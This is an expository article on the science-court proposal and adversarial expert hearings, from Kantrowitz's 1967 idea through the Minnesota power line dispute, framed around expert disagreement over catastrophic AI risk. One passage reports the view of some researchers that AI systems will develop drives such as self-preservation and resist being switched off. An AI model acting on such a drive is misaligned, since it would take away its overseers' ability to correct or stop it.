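# Science courts and adversarial expert hearings for disputed AI risk claims

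## What a science court is, and what AI experts disagree about

A science court is a public hearing in which opposing experts argue a disputed factual question before scientifically trained judges, who report on the facts but do not recommend policy. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed it in 1967, and nobody has yet fully tested it. It is meant for a common situation in which officials must make a decision by a deadline, the decision depends on a technical fact, and the specialists who know most about that fact disagree.

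Catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI systems cause harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction, now puts officials in this position. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His colleague Evan Hubinger, who works on making Anthropic's systems act on human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported that policymakers from Washington to Sacramento were racing to impose new rules. Other specialists found the scenario implausible. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with doctorates in computer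 science and microbiology, argued that automated work on a deadly virus would probably fail because sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right. A legislator who reads both sides has no obvious way to tell who is right about the virus.

### Hearings, committees and reports

An adversary procedure is a way of finding facts in which each side presents its own case and attacks the other's before someone who takes neither side. Its main tool is cross-examination, in which one side questions the other side's witness, who has to answer in front of the person deciding. A referee enforces the rules of the hearing but does not decide the question. In a science court, each side has a case manager who assembles and argues its scientific case, and expert judges write the findings. Other hearings leave the conclusion to a lay panel, a group without expertise in the disputed subject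 that hears from experts. A citizens' jury is a small lay panel, recruited to reflect the population, that questions witnesses over several days and writes recommendations.

A reactor dispute from the early 1970s shows how a hearing differs from the usual ways of consulting experts. Nuclear reactors have an emergency system meant to deliver water to the hot core if ordinary cooling fails. The nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg wrote in his 1972 essay *Science and Trans-Science* that small experiments at Idaho Falls raised doubts about whether this system would work, and that other experts severely challenged the experiments.

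Suppose a regulator wants to know whether the water will reach the reactor core. If it appoints an advisory committee, a dozen specialists read the test results, question the engineers and confer until they can give advice. If it commissions a consensus report, the authors review the published work and publish what they can all agree on, so the Idaho dispute may be reduced to a sentence about remaining uncertainty. In an adversarial hearing, the critic asks the designer in public which full-size test shows the water reaching the core, and the designer asks the critic why a result from a small rig should hold for a full-size reactor. The judges record which answers withstood questioning, and outsiders can see the weak step in each argument.

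Weinberg, who knew reactor licensing hearings well, doubted that this always helps. He argued that cross-examination shows whether a witness is honest, but that the issue in science is whether the witness is competent, which a hearing run by lawyers does not reliably establish. He also reported an objection by Harold Green, a professor who had studied nuclear licensing, that the people who speak for the public at such hearings usually know less than the company's experts. Weinberg replied that the regulator's own staff examined each application in depth before the hearing.

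### Questions that science can state but not answer

A science court depends on fact-value separation, the attempt to decide what is true separately from what should be done about it. The judges would rule on whether the emergency cooling works, and elected officials would decide how much safety to pay for. Weinberg thought this division leaves out a large class of questions, which he called trans-scientific because they can be stated in scientific terms but science cannot answer them.

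His main example concerns very low doses of radiation. Experiments at high doses had shown that 30 roentgens of X-rays double the rate of spontaneous mutation in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, then 150 millirems, about the yearly dose that regulators accepted at the time, raises the rate by 0.15/30, or 0.5%. To check that directly at 95% confidence, an experimenter would need about 8 billion mice. At 60% confidence, the number falls to 195 million.

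The numbers are so large because the sample needed to detect a difference grows roughly with the inverse square of that difference. Weinberg's figures fit this rule. For a dose about thirty times higher, he estimated that some 10 million mice would be needed, roughly 800 times fewer, which is close to the 900 times the rule predicts. But a result at the higher dose answers the question at the lower one only if one already knows how the effect changes with dose between them, which is the point in dispute.

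Committees have worked on this question ever since. *The LNT Debate in Radiation Protection* (Mossman, 2014) recounts that an American advisory council in 2001 and the National Academies in 2005 both kept the proportional model because the data did not overwhelmingly support another. Three decades of reports gave regulators a working assumption but did not settle the factual question.

Weinberg's other example was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident, which engineers put at around one in ten million per reactor per year. They calculated this by multiplying the failure rates of components along each chain of events they had imagined. Nobody could check the estimate, since that would take something like 1,000 reactors running for 10,000 years, and nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every chain. He also included questions about what a particular person will do, because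 human behavior varies too much to predict exactly, and about which research is most worth doing, because the answers depend on taste and values.

Weinberg preferred to settle plainly scientific questions by the ordinary methods of science, experiment and peer criticism. He recommended adversary procedures for trans-scientific questions, largely because confrontation forces scientists to admit where their knowledge stops. He complained that in the bitter American dispute over low-dose radiation, neither side had been willing to say that the question could not be resolved. His position fits awkwardly with the science court, whose judges are supposed to issue findings, because on his view the procedure is most useful where the firmest finding may be that nobody knows.

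### How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

The probability that AI destroys humanity is much like that of Weinberg's reactor accident, except that there are no component failure rates to multiply. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". He also said that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

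Researchers have nonetheless asked for estimates. The largest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, whose *FAQ* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,321 of them how likely it was that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2% (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026).

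AI Impacts collected answers for the newest round of its survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the group wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median had doubled to 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When the group pooled 1,489 answers to three versions of the question, respondents split almost evenly between those who put the risk below 10% and the 51% who put it at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

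Only about a tenth of those invited replied. The AI Impacts team thinks the sample underrepresents people at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues it was drawn from. The answers also depend heavily on wording. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave 2098 as the equivalent date for machines being able to automate every occupation. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so at least one of the two answers cannot be a considered forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a wider gap, of more than 69 years, in earlier answers to similar questions.

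*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several higher estimates from individual researchers. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These estimates cover different outcomes and periods. The probability of "extinction or disempowerment" is at least as high as the probability of extinction alone, and the risk over all future time is at least as high as the risk over ten years. Hubinger's 10% for extinction within a decade is therefore a much stronger claim than the survey's median of 10%. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) also found that both people who warn of the risk and their critics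 use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" more or less interchangeably. They distinguish two routes to extinction that public debate tends to conflate: people misusing AI, for instance to make biological weapons, and AI systems pursuing goals of their own against human interests. Before anyone could testify, a hearing would have to specify the outcome, the route to it and the date by which it would happen.

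Poll results depend as much on who answers. Before a public event at Harvard on AI risk, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey, compared with 16.2% among the researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap largely to the kind of person who attends such an event, along with changes in the wording and the two years between the polls. AI systems are not neutral witnesses either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a median of 10.0% from 241 language models given the survey question, with far less spread than among human experts. The published polls were probably in the models' training data.

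The AI Impacts figures illustrate why facts and values need separating. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of the 2024 respondents chose a faster pace than the current one, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Many people who accept a serious chance of disaster evidently do not want to slow down.

### Why they disagree

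Surveys of experts' estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, informally called "P(doom)", show how much experts disagree but not why. Field (2025) studied the reasons in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* He started from two extremes: Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the probability at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who puts it below 1%. Field sent a questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers. The 111 who replied rated their agreement with nine statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

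The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that users can switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge on their own. Overall, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, but 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them.

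Field also asked respondents how familiar they were with certain terms. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that systems with very different final goals will pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments.

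That is possible, but his data fit the reverse explanation about as well, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. The correlations are also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship that also funded the survey. And when Field had respondents read a short text, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, their opinions barely moved. Reading a few pages is a much weaker test than days of questioning, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a hearing would convert the experts themselves.

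Koçak, Puranam and Truong released *Why They Disagree* in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026. They used several language models to break down the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman interview podcast between 2018 and 2026. Each premise was classified as a fact about the present, a forecast, a claim about what causes what, a definition, or a judgement of value. The models then paired optimistic with pessimistic arguments and looked for the premises on which the two clashed. A clash counted as a root if it did not depend on another clash in the same pair.

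Of the 9,182 pairs compared on existential risk, 82% had conclusions that contradicted each other. Causal claims made up 40.1% of the roots, forecasts 25.7%, present facts 19.0%, values 11.1% and definitions about 4%. The figure for present facts is about half of what their share of the premises would predict.

The comparison of LeCun with Yampolskiy is an example of such a breakdown. Both consider extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They disagree about whether AI capability will arrive gradually enough for safety work to keep up, and whether a world with many well-behaved AI systems could recover from the failure of a bad one. Either question could be a crux, a question whose answer would bring two disagreeing people closer together.

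The percentages are limited evidence because one host chose the guests and because speakers often leave their values unstated, so the models had to infer them. Human reviewers checked 200 extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, which supports the extraction more than the later sorting of clashes into types. Still, Koçak and colleagues can point to an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree worked together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. It took months and also traced the dispute to forecasts and causal models, with moral conflict playing a minor part.

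### Present systems, future systems and evidence

Experts disagree even about what present systems do, the part of the dispute closest to ordinary fact-finding, and they disagree partly over what words mean. In an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already exists, while 52.4% said that reaching it will take a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the definition they were shown: a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The poll is small and comes from the trade press, but it suggests that a judge would have to ask "which tasks, and how well?" before hearing testimony on whether a system is general.

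Evidence from Koçak and colleagues suggests that most of the disagreement over extinction is about how the technology will develop. Nobody can inspect a system that does not exist, but some forecasts can be checked when their dates arrive, and experiments can test some causal claims on smaller or earlier systems. Other questions, such as whether humanity could recover from losing control, resemble Weinberg's example of a reactor accident because nobody wants to run the direct test.

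Experts also disagree about what counts as evidence, and new results alone can't settle that. Field borrows a distinction between an engineering approach, based on the failures of existing systems, and a philosophical approach, based on reasoning about very advanced systems in the limit, including thought experiments. One of his respondents dismissed a forecast because it extrapolated from a graph, which he thought nobody with a scientific mind would do. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be open to disproof. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction, told the same outlet that an AI system might make new organisms in an automated laboratory. Xing disputes that claim directly with his objections about temperature and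 assembly, while Khlaaf objects that nobody has said what observation would show it to be false.

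## The science court proposal, 1967–1977

In 1967 Arthur Kantrowitz, who founded and ran the Avco Everett Research Laboratory, an industrial laboratory near Boston, published *Proposal for an Institution for Scientific Judgment* in *Science*. The article set out an idea he had first presented in testimony to Congress. It concerned what he called "mixed decisions", in which a government has to combine very recent science with political or moral choices and cannot wait for the scientists to agree. Disputes over supersonic airliners and the pesticide DDT were typical of the period.

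Governments usually turned to an advisory committee in such cases. According to Jurs (2010), *Science Court*, Kantrowitz rejected committees because their members often arrived with their minds made up and did not have to account to the public for their advice. He proposed three rules instead. An institution should examine the scientific part of a decision separately from the political and moral part. The judges should not also be advocates, because advocates lack the objectivity needed for a final decision. The institution should also publish its judgements, so that outsiders could hold the judges to account and reuse the analysis in later disputes.

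The article drew little response, but other people were reaching similar conclusions. The legal scholar Harold Korn had complained in 1966 that American courts tolerated very inaccurate results on technical questions. In 1972 Weinberg recommended adversary procedures for the questions he called trans-scientific. In a 1973 comparison of the public fights over nuclear power and water fluoridation, the sociologist Allan Mazur found that the experts mostly talked past each other.

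Mazur proposed that disagreeing experts confront each other before scientifically competent judges from outside the dispute. The judges would say whether a certain number of cancers might occur in a population that received a given dose of radiation, but not whether society should accept those cancers in exchange for some amount of electricity. If the experts disagreed because of gaps in knowledge, the judges would report that, and perhaps whether more research could close the gaps. The physicist Hans Bethe suggested that Mazur contact Kantrowitz, and when he did, he learned that Kantrowitz had made a similar proposal years earlier. In *The Science Court*, a memoir of the affair, Mazur (1993) acknowledged that Kantrowitz had the idea first and said that they differed mainly in fervour, with Kantrowitz always more certain that the court would work.

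Kantrowitz tried again in 1975 with an article in *American Scientist*. He repeated his three rules and added two features that made the scheme, which had resembled an advisory committee with better rules, look much more like a court. Each side's advocate could now cross-examine the other side, and a standing group of distinguished people would devote themselves to judging. Jurs identifies this article as the point when the proposal became one for a true, permanent court.

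### The Ford administration's task force

This time the idea found backers. Public disputes between experts had become hard to ignore. The *New York Times* ran an advertisement in which hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power and, on another day, one in which hundreds supported it. In early 1976, President Gerald Ford's administration set up a task force to study the proposal under the Presidential Advisory Group on Anticipated Advances in Science and Technology. Kantrowitz chaired the task force and arranged for Mazur to join. By May, *Physics Today* had run the headline "Advisory group recommends test of science court".

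The name "science court" came from outsiders. Kantrowitz preferred "Institution for Scientific Judgment", but in February 1976 the journalist Daniel Greenberg wrote a mocking article about plans for a "science court", and the *New York Times* picked up the phrase and illustrated it with laboratory instruments in judges' robes. Critics were soon writing about a "supreme court" of science. Mazur thought the name "science court" did harm almost from the start because it reminded people of Galileo's trial.

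The task force published its interim report in *Science* in August 1976. The journal *Risk* later reprinted it as *The Science Court Experiment*, under the names of Kantrowitz, Kennedy and Seitz (1993). Mazur says that he and Kantrowitz wrote most of it, and that the editor of *Science* printed it without peer review. Kantrowitz, who invented the science court, therefore chaired the official inquiry into it and, by Mazur's account, helped write the findings, which his own second rule would have forbidden. The interim report is better read as a detailed proposal from the idea's supporters than as an independent assessment.

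### How the hearing would run

The task force planned a series of experimental hearings on important policy issues, with measures for evaluating how well they went. James Martin, a law professor at the University of Michigan, used saccharin, an artificial sweetener that some scientists suspected of causing cancer, as an example of the procedure (Martin (1979), in *Can Government Deal with Science?*). The details of the testimony below are illustrative.

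The organisers would pick an issue on which the government already had to make a decision, such as whether to ban saccharin. The task force wanted the US National Science Foundation to pay for the first case.

The court would invite interested groups to propose how they would argue each side, then choose case managers from among the proposals, much as an agency chooses contractors. The case managers would therefore normally already hold the position they argued. For saccharin, a group of industry scientists might bid for one side and a group of cancer researchers for the other.

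Under the science court proposal, scientific agencies would jointly select at least three judges. *Science Court Proposal in Retrospect* (Banks, 1980) describes these judges as established scientists from fields next to the one in dispute, with no part in the dispute themselves. In a dispute over saccharin, for example, a biochemist who worked on other compounds might qualify, but a toxicologist who had spent years studying saccharin would not. A neutral referee would enforce the rules.

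Each case manager would then break the issue down into statements of fact and send them to the other side. The judges would check that no statement contained a policy preference. They could allow "Rats that eat large amounts of saccharin develop more bladder tumours than other rats" because researchers can test it, but not "Saccharin is too dangerous to sell".

*Challenge.* The opposing manager would accept or challenge each statement. The industry side might accept the result in rats but challenge the next statement, that people who drink diet soda also face a higher risk. Unchallenged statements would go straight into the final report. Mazur considered this the task force's most important addition to the earlier designs, because the list of agreed facts would be useful even if the hearing went no further. But the judges would not examine the agreed statements, so an error that both sides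 shared would enter the report as accepted fact.

The disputed statements would go to a public hearing. Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, described the questioning as an analogue of cross-examination. Martin expected it to be informal and thought the sides could ask questions aloud or in writing. The cancer researchers' manager would have to explain why the effect of a large dose in a rat is a guide to the effect of a small dose in a person, and the industry's manager would have to explain why it is not and what evidence would show that.

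The court's final report would have three parts. The first would list the statements that both sides accepted. The second would give each contested statement with the judges' opinion on it. The third would list the questions the judges could not answer because the knowledge did not exist, and the judges could suggest research that might provide it. A report on saccharin, for example, would not recommend for or against banning it.

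The third part might well have mattered most in the saccharin case. The risk at ordinary human doses raises the difficulty Weinberg described with his billions of mice, since expert debate cannot reveal an effect too small to detect in any affordable study. A science court could still have told officials which steps in the argument from rats to people had evidence behind them and which were assumptions.

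### Leesburg and the twenty-eight endorsements

The task force invited scientists and lawyers to discuss the plan at a colloquium in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1976. The American Association for the Advancement of Science, the U.S. Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored it. About 250 people came, including scientists, lawyers, engineers, officials and reporters. Mazur remembered eating lunch with a Nobel laureate, the president's science adviser and the anthropologist Margaret Mead.

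Mead arrived as the proposal's best-known critic, but by the end she supported a trial. Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, quotes her from the proceedings as calling existing institutions "totally unsatisfactory" and saying that a new one was needed. Her support for Kantrowitz's proposed replacement was only conditional.

Attendees disagreed about how the meeting had gone. Kantrowitz reported that most participants endorsed the proposal, with notable exceptions. E. M. Leeper wrote in *BioScience* that the opponents were clearly in the minority, but Wil Lepkowski wrote in *Nature* that "nothing was really decided". Jurs, who compares these accounts, finds they agree that the critics had their say, the task force still intended to run a test, and interest was high.

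The plan received its broadest support in January 1977, but sources differ on who gave it. Jurs writes that twenty-eight leading scientific organisations endorsed the test, including the American Chemical Society and the American Physical Society. He cites a *New York Times* article of 2 January 1977 headlined "28 Leaders Endorse Science Court Test". Mazur cites the same article but writes that the leaders of the major scientific societies had endorsed the experiment. The twenty-eight were therefore almost certainly people, many of whom presumably headed societies, which would explain why Jurs counted organisations. The distinction matters because a society's president can sign a statement without its members having taken a position. The leaders also endorsed only an experiment, not a permanent court.

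### Why federal support ended

At that point a test of the science court looked close. Kantrowitz had said after Leesburg that the only remaining obstacle was getting money from the National Science Foundation, and *Business Week* reported in mid-January that the foundation was preparing to accept bids. Both candidates in the 1976 presidential election had endorsed the idea when a chemistry magazine asked them about science policy. Jimmy Carter, who won, had spoken of the need for objective evaluations of scientific evidence.

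Carter took office later that month, and the plan for a federal test faded without any announcement. Minnesota's governor proposed a science court for a power line dispute, but the two sides never agreed on how to run it. Ronald Reagan still had to take a position on the idea as a candidate in 1980, and he endorsed public discussion of controversial science, but by then few people were seriously considering Kantrowitz's court.

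The two men closest to the project explained its end differently. Mazur wrote that Carter's White House was not hostile but had other priorities, and he thought the science court had become too controversial to succeed. Kantrowitz believed that politicians and scientists in Washington had paid lip service to new procedures but did not want an institution they might be unable to control. His explanation might be true, but he offered no evidence that any official stopped the test for this reason. A simpler explanation fits the dates. An advisory group to the previous president had promoted the scheme, and Carter had little reason to finish his predecessor's experiment.

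Martin liked the proposal but raised another difficulty in 1979. He thought the science court might be too grand for most of the decisions it was meant to help. A large public inquiry makes sense for a question of national importance but is hard to justify when an agency is only deciding whether to trim a few thousand dollars from a budget. He suggested that a small group write general guidelines and that a second group help agencies fit them into their existing hearings. The guidelines would preserve some form of cross-examination, require uncertainty to be labelled, and keep the judges or referees neutral. According to Martin, Kantrowitz had also begun to emphasize the procedure more than a new institution.

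### Separating facts from values

Critics attacked the plan from the summer of 1976 onwards. In a letter to *Science* before the Leesburg meeting, Earl Callen argued that the facts in a policy dispute were harder to separate from the rest of it than the task force assumed. Barry Casper added that someone has to choose which questions the court will hear, and that this choice depends on political judgement and values. He also thought it undesirable to separate the facts even where this was possible, because facts become important only when considered alongside what is at stake.

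Kantrowitz replied that separation is a matter of degree, saying "you can better separate facts and values if you try." He accepted that the decision to try is itself a value judgement, but argued that an official who controls both the statement of the facts and the choice of policy will be tempted to slant the facts to make the policy seem to fit the audience's values, especially when the audience has no first-hand knowledge of the facts. He made the same point against a 1993 report on government reform by Vice President Al Gore, who doubted that scientific and policy issues could be separated and recommended science advisory boards. Kantrowitz asked whose values the members of those boards would represent.

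This argument works against Callen. To be useful, a hearing only has to separate facts from values better than a committee that mixes the two without telling officials. Kantrowitz also cited David Hume and Karl Popper, who held that no statement of fact can by itself yield a decision about what to do. That is true, but it does not answer Casper's objection that values shape which facts people look for.

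Mazur had a more practical reply. He agreed that some evaluation enters all human discussion, but he worried about the obvious pattern in which people who favour a policy come up with different "facts" from people who oppose it. He thought values that both sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, could remain in the statements without doing harm. His example was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside buried chemical waste, where investigators could ask whether the leaking chemicals had made residents ill without first deciding what anyone owed them. He also said small trials had shown that separating facts from values was easy in practice.

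The distinction between blatant and harmless values is good, but the claim that separation is easy needs evidence from disputes with more at stake than a university exercise. It also doesn't address Casper's point about the choice of question. For example, in *Contemplating a Science Court* (1987), Garfield thought a science court could assess whether the Reagan administration's planned missile shield in space was technically feasible and what it would cost compared with other ways of achieving the same ends, leaving aside whether to build it. But that comparison depends on the ends. A shield meant to protect cities must stop nearly every missile, while one meant only to make an attacker unsure of success can miss many. Someone has to choose the goal before the engineers can testify, and that choice could decide which side wins.

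Martin also saw value judgements in the mathematical models that scientists often use. When scientists do not know the true value of a variable, they assume one, and Martin considered each assumption a policy question because it is a decision about how to proceed in ignorance. Regulators make such a decision when they assume that radiation damage is proportional to dose. Martin proposed requiring scientists to identify each assumption and show how it affects the certainty of the final answer. Cross-examination seems well suited to this, since the opposing side has every reason to look for the assumptions. Officials would still have to make the value judgements it exposed.

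### Who could be a judge

Richard Talbott argued that the task force's criteria for choosing judges were contradictory, because excluding people with firm opinions about a technical dispute would also exclude most of those who understood it well enough to judge it. Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist of science, also doubted that anyone could find judges without a predisposition, and she thought the method for choosing advocates was unworkable.

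The task force responded by proposing judges from adjacent fields. A scientist from a neighbouring discipline can evaluate an experiment and its controls but has no published position to defend. This weakens Talbott's argument, which works only if nobody but the specialists in a dispute can follow it. In many disputes other people can follow it well enough to judge the evidence. A statistician, for example, can tell whether a study had enough subjects to support its conclusion without being an expert on the disease.

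Whether judges would be impartial often enough depends on the dispute, and argument alone cannot settle it in general. Judges whose fields are further from the question are less likely to have an opinion on it, but more likely to miss errors that a specialist would catch. Judges from a neighbouring field may also have loyalties. A physicist from outside reactor engineering, for example, might still want nuclear power to succeed. The task force could have tested for predisposition by asking judges for their opinions before a case and comparing them with the findings afterwards, or by giving the same case to two panels from different disciplines. If the panels disagreed along disciplinary lines, Nelkin would have been right about predisposition.

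Casper objected more basically that the court did not need judges. He thought elected officials and citizens could weigh the evidence themselves, without scientists deciding for them, if the public took part in the debate early enough. Mazur came to agree in a way. After the small trials, he concluded that the final list of disputed statements would consist of questions nobody could yet answer, and that the court could do without a panel. Don Scroggin, a Washington lawyer, had proposed something similar in the 1970s, which he called a "conflict-clarifying conference". A referee would help the two sides write a joint paper listing what they agreed on and explaining why they disagreed about the rest, with no official finding.

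Removing the judges avoids the problem of finding neutral ones. But officials with a deadline then lose what they wanted most, a considered opinion about which side has the better evidence. The change makes sense only if Mazur was right that the questions left at the end are always unanswerable. Whether he was right depends on which disputes reach a hearing and how well the sides argue them, so a few university exercises cannot show that his claim holds generally.

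### Arguing to win

The adversary procedure also had critics. Abraham Sofaer, a law professor at Columbia University, called it "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth, because adversary hearings put due process and fairness ahead of whether a claim is valid. Others warned that the task force was confusing a fair hearing with an accurate one, and that advocates care about winning and are expensive. Scientists do not usually settle questions by appointing an advocate for each answer.

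Martin replied that scientists can treat every theory as provisional and wait indefinitely for a better one, but a government that has to decide about a food additive may do more harm by waiting than by acting on an imperfect finding. Courts have long experience of producing reasonably reliable answers that settle a particular dispute. He thought the worst faults of legal fact-finding came from the history of the legal system, so a new institution could avoid many of them. He particularly wanted to keep cross-examination because he had often read two scholarly discussions that reached opposite conclusions without answering each other's arguments. A hearing would force the writers to answer them.

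Kantrowitz's rule about judges and advocates has a similar effect. Case managers are not expected to be objective, so the judges know they want to win and can allow for it. A committee member who wants to win, by contrast, also helps write the conclusion. Kantrowitz wanted a general norm that any scientist who addresses the public on a policy matter should be ready to answer questions from expert opponents. In 1973 Mazur had suggested that polarisation could help, because more extreme positions are easier to tell apart.

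A procedure can use partisans to find the truth if each has reason to expose the other's mistakes and somebody else decides. But it also needs sides with roughly equal skill and money, and judges who can tell a good answer from a confident one, and it cannot guarantee either. Weinberg's worry from the reactor hearings applies here, that questioning is better at showing whether a witness is honest than whether the witness is competent. Scientific judges would presumably be better than lawyers at assessing competence.

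None of this shows that a science court would be right more often than a committee. One could test this by giving both the same dispute, preferably one that later research was about to settle, and seeing which came closer to the right answer. Nobody ran such a test. Kantrowitz said that experience had confirmed his expectation that expert questioning reduces "self-serving noise", but he was relying on trials that he and Mazur had organised.

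### False authority

Critics objected most fiercely to what would happen after the judges had reported. The biologist Barry Commoner, who chaired the Scientists' Institute for Public Information, called the plan "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". At Leesburg, critics asked whether a little-known scientist could ever challenge a supreme court of science. Nelkin argued, less dramatically and more plausibly, that readers might take the findings as definitive and overlook the qualifications, giving a judgement more authority than the judges had intended. Other critics feared that funding agencies would stop supporting researchers whose side had lost.

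Kantrowitz answered in 1977 that any finding would be valid only until new evidence appeared, and that the court would recommend no policy. It would state what scientists knew and did not know about one question at one time. He later called this an interim statement of the facts, and argued that the most important facts to keep in view are the admissions of ignorance. Mazur said the intention had been the opposite of what the critics feared.

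Kantrowitz described what the science court's judges would write, while Nelkin worried about how other people would use it. Even if the judges word a qualification carefully, a newspaper can leave it out of a headline. Finding out who was right would require tracking how a real report was used by the press, by agencies and in the next round of grant applications.

*Physics Today* reported in 1976 that Kantrowitz expected the court's findings to win widespread acceptance because opposing advocates would have contested every claim and the judges would have left values alone. That acceptance was the reason for holding a hearing instead of appointing another panel that opponents could dismiss as the establishment's. But the more people accept a finding because of its source, the harder it is for a dissenter to reopen it, and if nobody gives the finding special weight, officials gain little from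 the hearing. Publishing the record helps somewhat, since a dissenter can point to the exact answer that new evidence contradicts, which a critic of an unpublished committee discussion cannot do.

These disputes over how people would behave were a reason to run the experiment. In *Proposed "Science Court"*, a long defence of the proposal, Martin (1977) identified dangers but concluded that an experiment was justified, if only to see how the court worked in practice. At least some opponents agreed that the government should run one.

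## Small-scale trials and the Minnesota power line dispute

The first attempt to use the science court in a real dispute concerned a power line. In 1972 two electricity cooperatives, the Cooperative Power Association and the United Power Association, began planning a coal-fired plant in North Dakota and a 400,000-volt direct-current line to carry its output to Minnesota. The Minnesota stretch would cross nine counties and put 659 towers on the land of 476 owners. In an interview held by the Studs Terkel Radio Archive, Paul Wellstone, a political scientist who backed the protest and later became a US senator, says the opposition began in June 1974, when a young farmer called Jim Nelson found out by accident that the line would run over his land and started talking to his neighbours.

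The farmers objected that towers set diagonally across fields would interfere with irrigation and aerial spraying and lower the value of the land. They also objected to how consultants had planned the route, scoring land by importance and giving high numbers to airports, highways and wildlife areas and zero to farmland. Opponents suspected the cooperatives of inflating their demand forecasts and feared that the line would harm people and livestock. Under the task force's rules, a science court could have considered the health claim and perhaps the forecasts, but not whether a farm should count for less than an airport.

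The state had already held 23 public hearings on the corridor and the route in 1975 and 1976, totaling about 130 hours, according to *Chronology of Power Line Events* (Botzek, 1978), a memorandum for a state senator. MinnPost's *In the 1970s some Minnesota farmers were very upset about a plan* (2020) reports that the state's environmental council then rejected the health claims and let construction go ahead. So Minnesota had an official answer to the main scientific question before anyone proposed a science court, and the farmers did not accept it.

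### Offers and refusals

On 18 March 1977 Minnesota's new governor, Rudy Perpich, told opponents of the power line that the National Science Foundation might pay for a science court. The timing was good because work along the route was on hold. The cooperatives had agreed in February to postpone it while an outside mediator met both sides, and on 22 March three judges hearing the farmers' lawsuits ordered all surveying and construction in Minnesota to stop.

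The mediator failed to get agreement on a science court during the pause, and the first funding, $5,440 from the Ford Foundation, came only in July. Jurs reports that the National Science Foundation would have considered a larger grant if the two sides had agreed to take part. A week after Perpich announced the Ford money, the judges ruled for the cooperatives. The state supreme court upheld the ruling on 30 September, and crews went back to work on 17 October. Protesters began blocking them a week later.

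According to Botzek, representatives of the protest groups agreed on 19 November to support the science court without insisting on a moratorium on construction while it sat. On 30 November the cooperatives refused to take part and suggested that the state instead appoint a scientific advisory committee, as a law passed that year allowed. On 15 December opponents meeting in the town of Lowry demanded a science court by 1 January. On 19 December Perpich announced that the cooperatives had changed their minds and would take part. The next day the opponents in Lowry decided to support a court only if construction stopped.

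Perpich told a group of opponents on 28 December that he had no power to stop it. On 17 January 1978 his office held a meeting to begin choosing case managers. It invited the cooperatives and the opponents who had earlier agreed to go ahead without a moratorium, but neither side came.

The cooperatives already had a permit and a judgement from the state's highest court, so a new hearing could only hurt or delay them. An advisory committee would have kept the question within the state's ordinary processes. The cooperatives accepted the science court after another three weeks of protests and arrests, on terms that let them keep building.

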